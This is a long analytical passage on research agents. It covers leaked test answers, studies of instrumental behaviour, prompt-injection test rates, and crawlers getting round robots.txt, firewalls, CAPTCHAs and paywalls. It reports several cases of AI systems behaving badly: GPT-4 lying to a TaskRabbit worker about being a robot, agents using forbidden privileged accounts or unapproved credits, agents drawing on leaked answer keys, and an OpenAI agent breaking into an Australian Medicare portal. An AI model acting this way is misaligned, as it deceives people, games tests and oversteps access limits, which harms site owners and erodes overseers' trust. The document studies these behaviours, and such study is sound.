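The grader in these tests compares only the final answer with the reference, so a correct answer gets the same mark whether the model recalled it, guessed it or found it through a long investigation. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure how agentic a system is. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 took no actions and reached 93.5% by reading documents that people had chosen for it, while GPT-5 chose its own searches and reached 70.1%.

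Changes in behaviour are more informative than changes in accuracy. When Rousseau and colleagues replaced good documents with bad ones, GPT-5-nano at medium effort fell from 83% to 41% correct, and AutoRefine, a small open search agent, fell similarly, from 67% to 28%. But the average cost of a GPT-5-nano run rose to 3.5 times what it had been, while AutoRefine's stayed the same. Only GPT-5-nano did more work when its searches stopped helping, which is the kind of adjustment that Kenton and colleagues use to define an agent.

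A simple tendency to search again after an unhelpful result could produce the same increase. A system that estimated the value of each search should eventually stop if no search returns anything useful. When every document was irrelevant, how long the GPT-5 models kept searching depended heavily on the effort setting the researchers chose. At low effort, they tended to stop and reply that they had no answer, whereas at high effort they tended to continue until they reached the limit of 100 calls.

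## Experiments on leaked answers, blocked pages and hostile instructions

Researchers publish many test sets together with their answers so that others can use them. A research agent that searches the live web while taking such a test may come across the answers, and readers can't tell from its accuracy score whether it did.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, measured how often search systems retrieve copies of the tests they are taking. They ran three of Perplexity's search products on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the system had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. About 3.4% of the questions from Humanity's Last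 Exam were contaminated, compared with 1% from SimpleQA and 2% to 4% from GPQA.

Perplexity's deep research product scored about 20 points higher on the contaminated questions from Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the leaked copies had helped. The effect on a whole test is small, though. If accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions, the overall score falls by half a point.

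The count is rough. The software flagged any Hugging Face address that contained a short string such as "hle", so it would have counted an address with the word "athlete" in it. It probably missed more copies than it wrongly flagged, because it didn't detect any on blogs, forums or other dataset sites. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that these agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, the low count isn't evidence that the agents avoided leaked answers.

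When OpenAI launched deep research, it reported in a footnote to the announcement that the answers to GAIA were widely available online and that it had blocked several websites before testing the model. If the published plasmon run used the same blocks, OpenAI may have blocked one of the pages that failed to load.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the text of retrieved pages as well as their addresses. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open system from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The agent read a page containing both the question and its answer for about 1% of the questions in the least affected set and 24% in the most affected one, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. In that set, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it read a leaked answer and 79% just after. The 19%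 figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted a missing provisional answer as wrong.

Reaching a leaked answer doesn't always improve the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam. It got 99 of the 100 right with web search and 97 without, so the leaks can't have helped much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detector flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that several copies of the model, working together, had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right.

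### Coming across an answer or looking for one

If an agent searches for a phrase from an exam question, the closest match may be a page that reprints the exam. An agent could also identify the test the question comes from and search for it by name. Only the second behaviour fits the earlier prediction that a system aiming at a high score has a reason to look for the answer key.

A list of visited pages can't separate these two cases, so the 3% that Han and colleagues found may include both. Wang and colleagues try to go further by treating a search result whose address points to a test collection or an exam site as a sign that the agent is looking for the test instead of medical knowledge. But their software checks only the addresses returned, not the agent's queries, and an exam question will bring up exam-preparation sites whatever the agent intended. By their measure, Tongyi Deep Research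 was looking for the test on three-quarters of the Indian exam questions, which is hard to believe.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish answers that leak into a model during training from answers that a model acquires during a run. They call the second kind active and classify it by the barrier the model crossed: the answer may be in the test environment's files, on the open web, or behind isolation that the model has to defeat. Defeating the isolation is strong evidence that the model was looking for the answer, because searching for a phrase can't do it. "Active" is too strong a word for much of what happens on the open web. For those cases, Angulo and colleagues recommend reading the record of the run, since the queries and reasoning can show whether the agent found the answer or derived it.

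Han and colleagues print part of a run in which Perplexity's deep research product compared its own calculation with the answer in a leaked dataset and adopted the dataset's answer. Its own answer was wrong, so a system designed only to find the correct answer could have done the same.

Exam websites sometimes list the options in a different order from the test, so that the right answer is C on the website and A in the test. Wang and colleagues noticed that the agent was sometimes misled by this at first and then corrected itself a turn or two later. It was evidently comparing the key with the question, not just copying a letter. This doesn't show whether the agent was aiming for a true answer or a high score, and these studies did not test that by planting a key with a mistake in it.

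Outside a test, there is nothing wrong with a research agent finding a page that contains the answer. A doctor who asks it a medical question wants it to do so. Angulo and colleagues accept this, and count access to an answer as contamination only when it lets a system get its score without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### Instrumental subgoals on paper

Other researchers test directly for the subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 76 written tasks in six categories, which test whether a model evades shutdown, hacks computer systems, runs copies of itself, hides unwanted behaviour, pretends to be aligned with its developers' aims, or deceives people. A second language model scores each response from 0 to 1 for reasoning of this kind. The instrumental rate is the share of responses that score at least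 0.5.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the test to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model is useful for this because its makers released copies from many stages. It first learned to imitate example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse ones. In the last stage, it practised problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and earned an outcome reward for getting them right, as in Search-R1.

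| Stage of training | Instrumental rate | Responses out of 76 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 19 |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% | 29 |
| 200 steps into outcome rewards | 46.1% | 35 |
| 800 steps | 22.4% | 17 |
| Final model | 11.8% | 9 |

The rate rose early and then fell to less than half its starting value, whereas it should have kept rising if outcome rewards steadily strengthened such tendencies. The rate for a larger version of the model also dropped overall. It started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%.

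The peak is less certain than the final figure. A second judge scored the same responses and agreed with the first on only 55% of them at step 200, little better than chance, compared with 88% for the final model. The researchers also cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If the later copies thought for longer, some of their responses may have ended before reaching a plan.

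Every copy of the model received the same 76 tasks, so differences in wording can't by themselves explain the rise and fall, though they could still affect how high the rate is. Alparslan and colleagues labelled each task by whether its language was openly harmful, whether it described a socially useful aim, and whether it presented people as obstacles. Together, these features explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Other features, such as how strongly a task suggests the behaviour the judge checks for, could explain much of the rest.

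The bigger limitation is that the judge scores what a model writes about a scenario. A model may describe how an AI would avoid shutdown because the task resembles the opening of a story where that happens. That model might never try to avoid shutdown when given tools, and a model that writes nothing suspicious might still try. The training also involved no web search, so the falling rate is only weak evidence about research agents.

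### Closing the permitted route

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave models command-line tools and checked what the models had done to the computer. The seven tasks resemble office work, and each has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent must use its assigned account to submit a computing job before a deadline, and the shortcut is to use an account with higher privileges. In another, the agent must keep a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the required approval.

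The researchers ran ten models three times on each task under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 runs, and three tasks accounted for 73, so 5.1% doesn't describe a typical model or task. Two of the eight conditions allowed the shortcut, so the rate also covers runs in which taking it broke no rule.

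In the condition most relevant to research agents, the official tools were still available but could no longer complete the task, so an agent that followed the rules would have to report failure. The models took the shortcut 15.7 percentage points more often than in the matching condition with a working official route, or in 33 more runs out of 210 per condition. If the value-of-information argument is right, agents should show the same pattern at login pages.

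Most models still did not take the forbidden shortcut. Even if all 86 cases had occurred in these two conditions, at most 59 could have been in the blocked condition, so at least seven in ten of its runs ended without the shortcut. A system whose only goal was to finish the task would have taken it almost every time.

Earlier experiments reported that models often sabotage attempts to shut them down, but according to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, follow-up work attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Their own prompts therefore state the task clearly and don't hint at the shortcut, which the agent has to discover in documents, logs and settings. Closing the regular route increased use of the shortcut more than telling the agent that success was critical or making the other framing changes they singled out. This is what one would expect if agents took the shortcut because it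 was useful.

The explanation could also be a simpler habit, in which an agent whose official command fails tries whatever other commands it can find, and one of those happens to be forbidden. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use "instrumental" to describe the agent's behavior, not its motive.

None of the seven tasks is a research question. The account task comes closest, because using a more privileged account to submit a job is similar to using someone else's login to read an article. The experiment therefore doesn't replace the more direct test suggested earlier, which uses a blocked page and an open copy of the same figure.

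### Instructions from strangers

In all these experiments, the goal comes from the user or the test. Prompt injection can replace that goal with someone else's. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the contents of web pages as one text. Developers mark where a page begins and ends, and train the model to treat the page as information rather than instructions. But the model learned this distinction only from examples, so it can make mistakes. Masking retrieved text during training, as Jin and colleagues did, doesn't stop the model from obeying instructions in that text.

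Anyone who can publish a web page can put text in front of a research agent that opens the page. OpenAI says an attacker could use this to extract private information or to change the answer, for example by getting the model to recommend the wrong product.

Before its wider release of deep research in February 2025, OpenAI tested five attacks, first on a version of the model without the additional safety training and then on the version it released. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

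| Aim of the attack | Text, before | Text, after | Images, before | Images, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer with a phrase such as "hacked" | 4.0% | 0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Answer with a phrase such as "access granted" | 3.1% | 0% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.5% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 2.6% |
| Recommend a website | 3.0% | 0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Do an unrelated translation | 1.5% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |

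The training clearly helped. Attacks that involved images worked more often than text attacks both before and after it, although the image tests were small. The fall from 18.5% to 2.6% reflects 5 successes in 27 attempts before training and 1 in 38 after. Where no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% for the test with 197 attempts and about 9% for the one with 32.

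All five attacks tried to change what the model wrote, and none tried to extract private information. To protect against that, OpenAI relied mainly on its limit on composing web addresses. OpenAI also expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those it tested. A fixed set of attacks is a fairly easy test because their writers can't try again. By February 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude in coding, computer use and web browsing against adaptive attackers, who change their approach when it fails.

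A hostile page can corrupt the summary even in a single-search system, where the model doesn't choose its own steps. A research agent is more exposed because it opens more pages, and an early page can influence which ones it opens next. The harm an attacker can do depends mostly on the system's tools. An attacker can only corrupt the report if the system is limited to reading cached pages and writing, but can do far more harm if the system can also open a user's email and send requests to any address.

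Whom the system acts for may matter more here than whether it is an agent. The adaptation test for agency from Kenton and colleagues could give the same result for a system that serves its user and for one that has started to follow instructions on a web page.

### From test rates to ordinary use

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose to run all eight conditions equally often, so the official route was blocked in one run out of eight. If it were blocked in one ordinary task out of a hundred, the same models would take fewer shortcuts overall without behaving any better. The difference between the blocked and open conditions is therefore more likely than the 5.1% average to carry over to ordinary use, though it also depends on the tasks and the models.

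The rate at which agents find leaked test answers is even harder to apply to everyday questions, because a question such as the price of a particular resident's parking permit has no posted answer key. For prompt injection, the tests could overstate or understate the everyday risk. OpenAI's testers showed the model a hostile instruction every time, whereas most ordinary pages contain none. But real attackers can keep only the attacks that work and target popular questions. An attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time would succeed about 50 times if 10,000 runs opened the page.

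Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made their tasks realistic and the stakes low partly for this reason. It's unclear which way such suspicion would skew the results, because a model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully, or might break them because it decides its actions have no real consequences.

Experiments are still the best way to find out what changes a model's behaviour, since they can keep everything else the same. But measuring how often research agents run into closed pages, and what they usually do next, requires records of ordinary runs and of the requests websites receive.

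## Records of research agents at CAPTCHAs, paywalls and crawler rules

Websites log the requests they receive. A typical entry includes the time, the page requested and the name of the visitor's software as given in the request, but not the user's question or anything the model wrote beforehand. If an AI system reads a page whose owner tried to keep it out, the owner can't tell from the log how that happened. The model may have decided to get round the barrier, the developer's software may never have checked for one, or a data supplier may have copied the page earlier and sold the copy. Only a decision by the model would be evidence that a research agent pursues access as an instrumental subgoal.

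### A request, a test and a price

The oldest barrier is robots.txt, a file that states which automated visitors may read which pages of a website. The Dutch software developer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994. Three in four of the world's top sites now publish one, according to *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, an article by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools. The file is only a request, so unless the site's owner has set up another barrier, the server will still send the page to a visitor that ignored the file.

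A CAPTCHA is a test, meant to be easy for people and hard for software, that a visitor must pass to get a web page. The visitor might have to pick out the pictures with traffic lights, or tick a box marked "I am not a robot" while the website's software examines the browser and its behaviour.

A paywall blocks both people and software without a subscription or payment. Bypassing one takes something the owner charges for. Ignoring robots.txt disregards the owner's wishes, and passing a CAPTCHA usually means that the website has misclassified software as a person.

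Many pages have no working barrier. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 popular websites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites stopped none of them. DataDome also saw AI requests to login pages rise eightfold in six months. A request for a login page isn't an attempt to break in, and some users ask an agent to log in for them, so the rise isn't necessarily the behaviour that the value-of-information argument predicts.

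### Three reasons to fetch a page

AI companies collect pages in bulk to train models and, separately, to build indexes for their search tools. A user-triggered fetch is a page request that an AI system makes in response to a user's prompt. Most companies use a different name for each of these three kinds of visit, so that a website can allow one and refuse another.

| Developer | Training | Search index | User-triggered fetch | Does robots.txt apply to the user-triggered fetch? |
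| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | It "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Google | Googlebot | Googlebot | Google-Agent, among others | Generally not |
| Perplexity | No separate bot | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | Generally not |

Googlebot appears twice because Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, classifies it as a crawler for both purposes.

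OpenAI says it makes an exception to robots.txt for ChatGPT-User because a user is involved. The trade news site PPC Land reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording that applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User. Google gives the same reason for excepting its own fetchers. In March 2026 it added Google-Agent to that group. Agents that run on Google's servers use this name when they navigate the web and perform actions.

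Anthropic says that its three bots honour robots.txt and that it will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs on the sites it crawls. Willison observed in May 2025 that Claude's web access appeared to obey robots.txt. Anthropic separately documents the browsers it hosts for Claude to complete users' tasks, so the promise about the three bots doesn't automatically cover those browsers.

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic began recognising a shared robots.txt signal meaning "no AI training", and Search Engine World (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI announced plans to support one. A publisher can use the signal to keep articles out of future models, but it doesn't affect a research agent that opens the same articles to answer a question.

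The exception is easiest to accept when a user pastes in a link and asks for a summary. The user could have opened that page in a browser without consulting robots.txt, and the software only saves them some reading. Google describes a fetcher in its general overview as a program that typically makes a single request for a user.

In the plasmon run, however, the user asked one question and the system chose nineteen requests. The user authorised the search in general without knowing which pages it would involve. A developer who relies on the exception treats the research agent as an extension of the user. Developers advertise these products for how much they can decide for themselves, but the more the system decides, the weaker the argument for treating it as an extension of the user.

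### How often fetchers follow the rules

Measuring compliance requires knowing how many sites have set rules. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked 10,000 of the most popular websites on 25 November 2026 and retrieved robots.txt from 6,368 of them. Of these sites, 16.8% disallowed GPTBot and 6.7% disallowed OAI-SearchBot. Site owners also disallow user-triggered fetchers much less often than they disallow training crawlers.

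AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot. That figure included 715 sites whose servers refused requests for robots.txt, which AnswerIndex had counted as blocking every bot. The robots.txt standard treats such a refusal as if the site had no rules, so AnswerIndex corrected the figure four days later. A site owner whose server refuses the request probably doesn't mean to allow every crawler, but a crawler that follows the standard will act as if they do.

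News publishers and other frequently cited sites are stricter. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that the share of reputable sites blocking AI bots rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, widening the gap in blocking between them and misinformation sites. A research agent that obeys robots.txt may therefore find unreliable pages easier to open than reliable ones, and the blocked pages are often the ones that would improve its answer most.

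The most widely quoted figures on compliance come from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells AI companies licensed access to their pages. TollBit found that in late 2025 AI bots ignored robots.txt about 30% of the time on average, and ChatGPT-User up to 42% of the time, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. OpenAI did not change its documentation until December, so either ChatGPT-User's behaviour changed before the documentation did, or many of the violations came in the last few weeks of the year.

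Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* cites TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), which found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached addresses the owners had disallowed in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. The drop from the earlier 30% is poor evidence of improvement, because the 15% figure covers only Europe and may count fetchers instead of requests.

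TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator promised to obey. The rule is clear, but it penalises well-known bots because more sites disallow them. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land points out that a bot cannot break a rule nobody has written, so a low count for a newer fetcher may only mean that few site owners know its name.

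Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* gives a very different result. Across more than 5,000 websites that use the company's analytics, bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time. But this figure covers all bots, and the crawlers of ordinary search engines and marketing tools make up more than 40% of their visits. AI assistants that fetch pages for users make up 3.8%. If the 98.5% and 3.8% figures describe the same visits and AI assistants committed every violation, they would be ignoring robots.txt about 39% of the time. The two companies' figures are therefore compatible, although the overall percentage doesn't show that assistants were responsible.

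In 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University tested whether bots obey crawler rules by varying the robots.txt files on the university's websites and tracking 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Because the researchers controlled the rules, this is better evidence of how bots respond to them than a count of violations on sites with existing rules.

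All of these measurements depend on bots identifying themselves accurately. According to Digiday, TollBit counted one AI visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in 50 two quarters earlier, but many scrapers are indistinguishable from people. Anonymous bots can be counted as human readers, and most of the evidence against AI companies comes from bots that identify themselves.

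The model probably has little to do with most of these violations. It requests a URL, and the developer's software either checks robots.txt before fetching the page or doesn't. OpenAI could change how often ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt without changing the model. A high bypass rate is therefore evidence about a company's policy, not evidence that models have learned to resist restrictions.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

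In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of hiding that it was behind some visits to websites. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages after they had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked them with a firewall. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

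The company bought several new domains that had no public links and that no search engine had indexed. It disallowed all automated visitors in robots.txt, added firewall rules against Perplexity's two declared bots, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers described the exact content of the pages. The text could not have come from training data or an ordinary search index, the most obvious innocent explanations.

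Corral and colleagues also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, it then received requests that were not identified as Perplexity's. They estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day from the declared fetcher. When a site successfully blocked both declared and undeclared requests, Perplexity used other websites and gave a less specific answer.

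By contrast, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt in the same test and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare replaced the rule with a block page, and no unidentified visitor followed in either case. The test took place four months before OpenAI withdrew its promise that the fetcher would follow robots.txt.

Perplexity disputed both the numbers and the principle. According to PC Gamer, Perplexity said that Cloudflare had probably misattributed to it millions of requests from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers running on remote computers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, and suggested that Cloudflare might have wanted publicity.

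If Perplexity is right about the traffic, Cloudflare overstated the scale by a factor of at least 65. But Perplexity didn't explain in its reply how the contents of the test sites reached its answers despite the blocks. A few requests through a supplier's browser would have been enough. Cloudflare's evidence that Perplexity got past the blocks is therefore much stronger than its estimate of how often this happened. Both companies also had money at stake. Cloudflare sells bot controls and had recently begun to offer website owners a way to charge AI crawlers.

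Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) argues that AI assistants have blurred the boundary between a bot and a service acting on a person's immediate needs. Older bots crawl the web on their own schedule, whereas an assistant fetches a page because someone wants to know what is on it. According to Fast Company Middle East, the company's position is that an agent should be able to access anything its human operator could. Amazon has since contested a similar claim in a court case over Perplexity's shopping assistant.

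Cloudflare's test supports this argument more than Cloudflare seems to have noticed. The testers asked about particular domains that nobody else knew existed, so each visit was about as clearly requested by a user as a test could make it. Perplexity has a reasonable case that robots.txt, which Koster wrote for crawlers, shouldn't govern such a visit. But that doesn't justify visiting under another name after a firewall has refused the first one, even if the purpose is harmless.

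The evidence suggests that the repeat requests came from software that Perplexity or its supplier had set up. Corral and colleagues observed the same pattern across tens of thousands of domains, as would be expected from a fixed procedure for failed requests. They couldn't see what the model did during the run, so they couldn't rule out that the model had initiated another attempt. The step that looks most like a research agent's own choice was turning to other websites when it couldn't open the page, which was harmless.

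### Ticking the box

The best-known story about an AI system and a CAPTCHA is older than research agents. In March 2023, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent evaluator METR. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

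GPT-4 had no browser in this test, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the pages to it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later went through the testers' notes and found that people had given the model more direction than OpenAI's short summary suggested. The episode shows that a model could lie when the truth might have kept it from completing its task, but not that GPT-4 would have turned to TaskRabbit without help. The plan also relied on a person to solve the CAPTCHA.

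In July 2025, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser on a virtual computer, Ars Technica reported on screenshots that a user had posted to Reddit. While converting a video on a website, the agent reached Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box. It wrote that it would tick the box and that "This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot", then continued with the conversion.

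This is the clearest case of the model taking the step by choice. The user had asked for a video, and the model recognised the purpose of the box and gave the task as its reason for ticking it. Ticking the box was an instrumental subgoal in Bostrom's sense. However, the choice may have involved very little thought about permission. People often tick boxes to continue on web pages, and a model that has learned from their browsing would tick this one too.

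It is also unclear whether the agent fooled Cloudflare's software. Corral and colleagues wrote a few days later that ChatGPT agent signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that lets a bot prove cryptographically who runs it. The software may therefore have recognised the agent and let it through. The agent faced only the box, without a picture puzzle, and the only evidence is one user's screenshots. They show that an agent got past the check, but not how often agents do so or what they do when the test is harder.

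### Paywalled articles in AI browsers

In October 2025, Aisvarya Chandrasekar and Klaudia Jaźwińska tested two AI browsers, which have a built-in assistant that can read and operate the pages the user visits, for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. They asked OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet for the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review*, and both produced it. They made the same request to the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity, and both replied that they couldn't get the article because the magazine had blocked the companies' crawlers.

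The comparison is useful because the testers gave different products the same request. They told the assistants to get the text, so neither assistant had to develop a goal of its own. The result depended on how each developer had set up its product to reach the text. To a website, the assistant in Atlas looks like a person using an ordinary Chrome browser. Some paywalls rely on the visitor's browser to hide the text, so the result also depended on which paywall the publisher had chosen.

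Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska also noticed that Atlas seemed to avoid articles from companies that were suing OpenAI. When asked to summarise an article from *PCMag*, whose owner was one of those companies, it drew on posts about the article, syndicated copies and other outlets' coverage. For a *New York Times* article, it used reporting on the same subject by four other news organisations.

OpenAI may have told Atlas to avoid those publishers, though this is inferred from a few examples. If so, the restriction stopped Atlas from accessing their articles directly, but Atlas still got much of the content from other sources. A researcher without a subscription would do the same, and reading four other newspapers' reports on an event is proper. Reassembling one article from fragments is closer to what the publisher wanted to prevent, even if every fragment was public.

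Paywalls have also come up in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which a new set of internal documents became public on 17 September 2026. The headline *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) quotes the argument that getting round a paywall would destroy the companies' defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. The alleged violation concerns the companies' conduct, not a model getting round a paywall on its own during a run.

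The documents contain stronger evidence about what happens after a system has read an article. Microsoft found that the rate at which users clicked through to the *Times* and the *Daily News* was 83% to 93% lower with its chatbot, Copilot, than with its ordinary search engine, Bing. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that its products "are largely substitutive". A publisher can lose a reader even when a run leaves only a log entry on its server. The threshold for side effects suggested earlier, a change that somebody else would have to undo, does not cover this loss.

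### The suits against Brave

A research agent can also read an article without visiting the publisher's website. Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine, sells AI companies access to its index of more than 30 billion pages. On 2 November 2026, the *New York Times* sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan. The *Chicago Tribune*, the *Orlando Sentinel* and the *New York Daily News* brought a similar suit within hours.

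The newspapers allege that Brave copies their journalism into the index and sells it. According to *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026), they say Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, so publishers have no name to put in robots.txt. Both complaints list Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. They compare Brave to a burglar who is also a "fence", a dealer in stolen goods, and accuse the customers of knowing what they were buying.

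Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*, reports that Brave's service for developers returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one story in the *Times*'s own test. If that result is typical, an AI system could receive nearly the whole article as a search result. The newspapers separately accuse Brave of circumventing technical protection through a browser setting that gets users past paywalls. The alleged circumvention happens when a person turns the setting on, and it need not involve a language model. Brave had not yet answered the complaints in court when Rijo wrote.

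The supplier therefore allegedly got past the publishers' barriers before any user had asked a question. A model that queries such an index receives text with no indication of the publisher's restrictions, so it can't follow them, and a record of the run would show an ordinary search.

Cached pages make research agents safer by preventing a run from submitting forms or adding load to a publisher's server. But buying copies from another company doesn't settle whether that company had permission to collect them. For instance, Anthropic's promise that its own bots honour robots.txt doesn't cover a page that another company's crawler collected.

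### Enforcement and proposed laws

Website owners who don't trust robots.txt can block requests before they reach the server. In July 2026, Cloudflare sorted AI visitors into those that train models, those that build search indexes, and those that act for a person in real time, which it calls agents. Agents include ChatGPT-User and models that operate a browser. Since 15 September, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, but only for domains new to its service. PPC Land explains that Cloudflare treats an advertisement as a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page.

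This classification depends on whom a bot is acting for and when, so a system that fetches a fixed list of pages and one that chooses its own would fall into the same group. It also works only if Cloudflare recognises the visitor. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven AI browsing agents against Cloudflare's detection, which caught one. The paper's own method caught all seven from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. As more agents use real browsers, a block on declared bots could mainly stop the agents that identify themselves.

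Lawmakers in New York and Britain have concentrated on deceptive crawlers. New York's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, and *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) describes it as aimed at bots that scrape news while evading detection. The act would forbid these bots to burden a news site's operation or cause it economic harm. A news organisation could seek a subpoena to find out who ran a bot, then ask a court for an injunction and damages. By June 2026 the bill needed only the governor's signature.

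The British proposal, the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill, also targets bots that conceal their purpose or who is behind them. Supporters were still drafting it in June, and Tobitt thought it unlikely to become law without the government's backing. Both measures would hold the people who deploy a bot responsible, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether the bot is an agent. Neither seems designed for a fetcher such as ChatGPT-User, which uses its real name and which OpenAI openly says may ignore robots.txt.

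The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital civil liberties group, opposes the New York bill. On 3 August, Alajaji and Noble (2026) announced a joint letter urging the governor to reject it, in *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*. The signatories argued that the bill, though presented as protecting local journalism, would harm free expression.

Tori Noble defended automated access more broadly in a June article for the foundation, which Techdirt republished. Journalists use automated access to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive uses it to preserve pages, and shoppers use it to compare prices. She grants that AI bots can overload websites and that publishers have reason to fear for their income. But she objects to technical standards that would let site owners admit only approved bots, because owners could then exclude competitors,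 critics or anyone who can't pay. One of the projects she criticises is Web Bot Auth, which ChatGPT agent uses to sign its requests.

Noble is right that a website that can identify every visitor can also discriminate among them. But anonymity does harm too, since an owner who can't tell a researcher's bot from a scraper has good reason to block both. Research agents are currently at a disadvantage if they identify themselves, because sites can easily refuse them, while an agent that passes for a person usually gets the page. A developer who trains an agent on the live web and rewards only correct answers would therefore also be rewarding it for passing as a person.

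## Incident reports of agents that broke into systems for information

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal's owner could have seen only the agent's requests, but OpenAI also had the task and the record of the run, so it could compare what the agent did with what it was asked to find out. Outsiders can do the same only if the developer publishes enough of the record, and in 2026 OpenAI began to publish some of it.

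### A question about medical spending

OpenAI's research team had the agent use the internet to research public spending on medicine, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that Australian officials also described the task as health research. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing old training and evaluation runs.

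Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried to get non-public medical data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public material.

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. The agent had made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, created a small test file, and read that file back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

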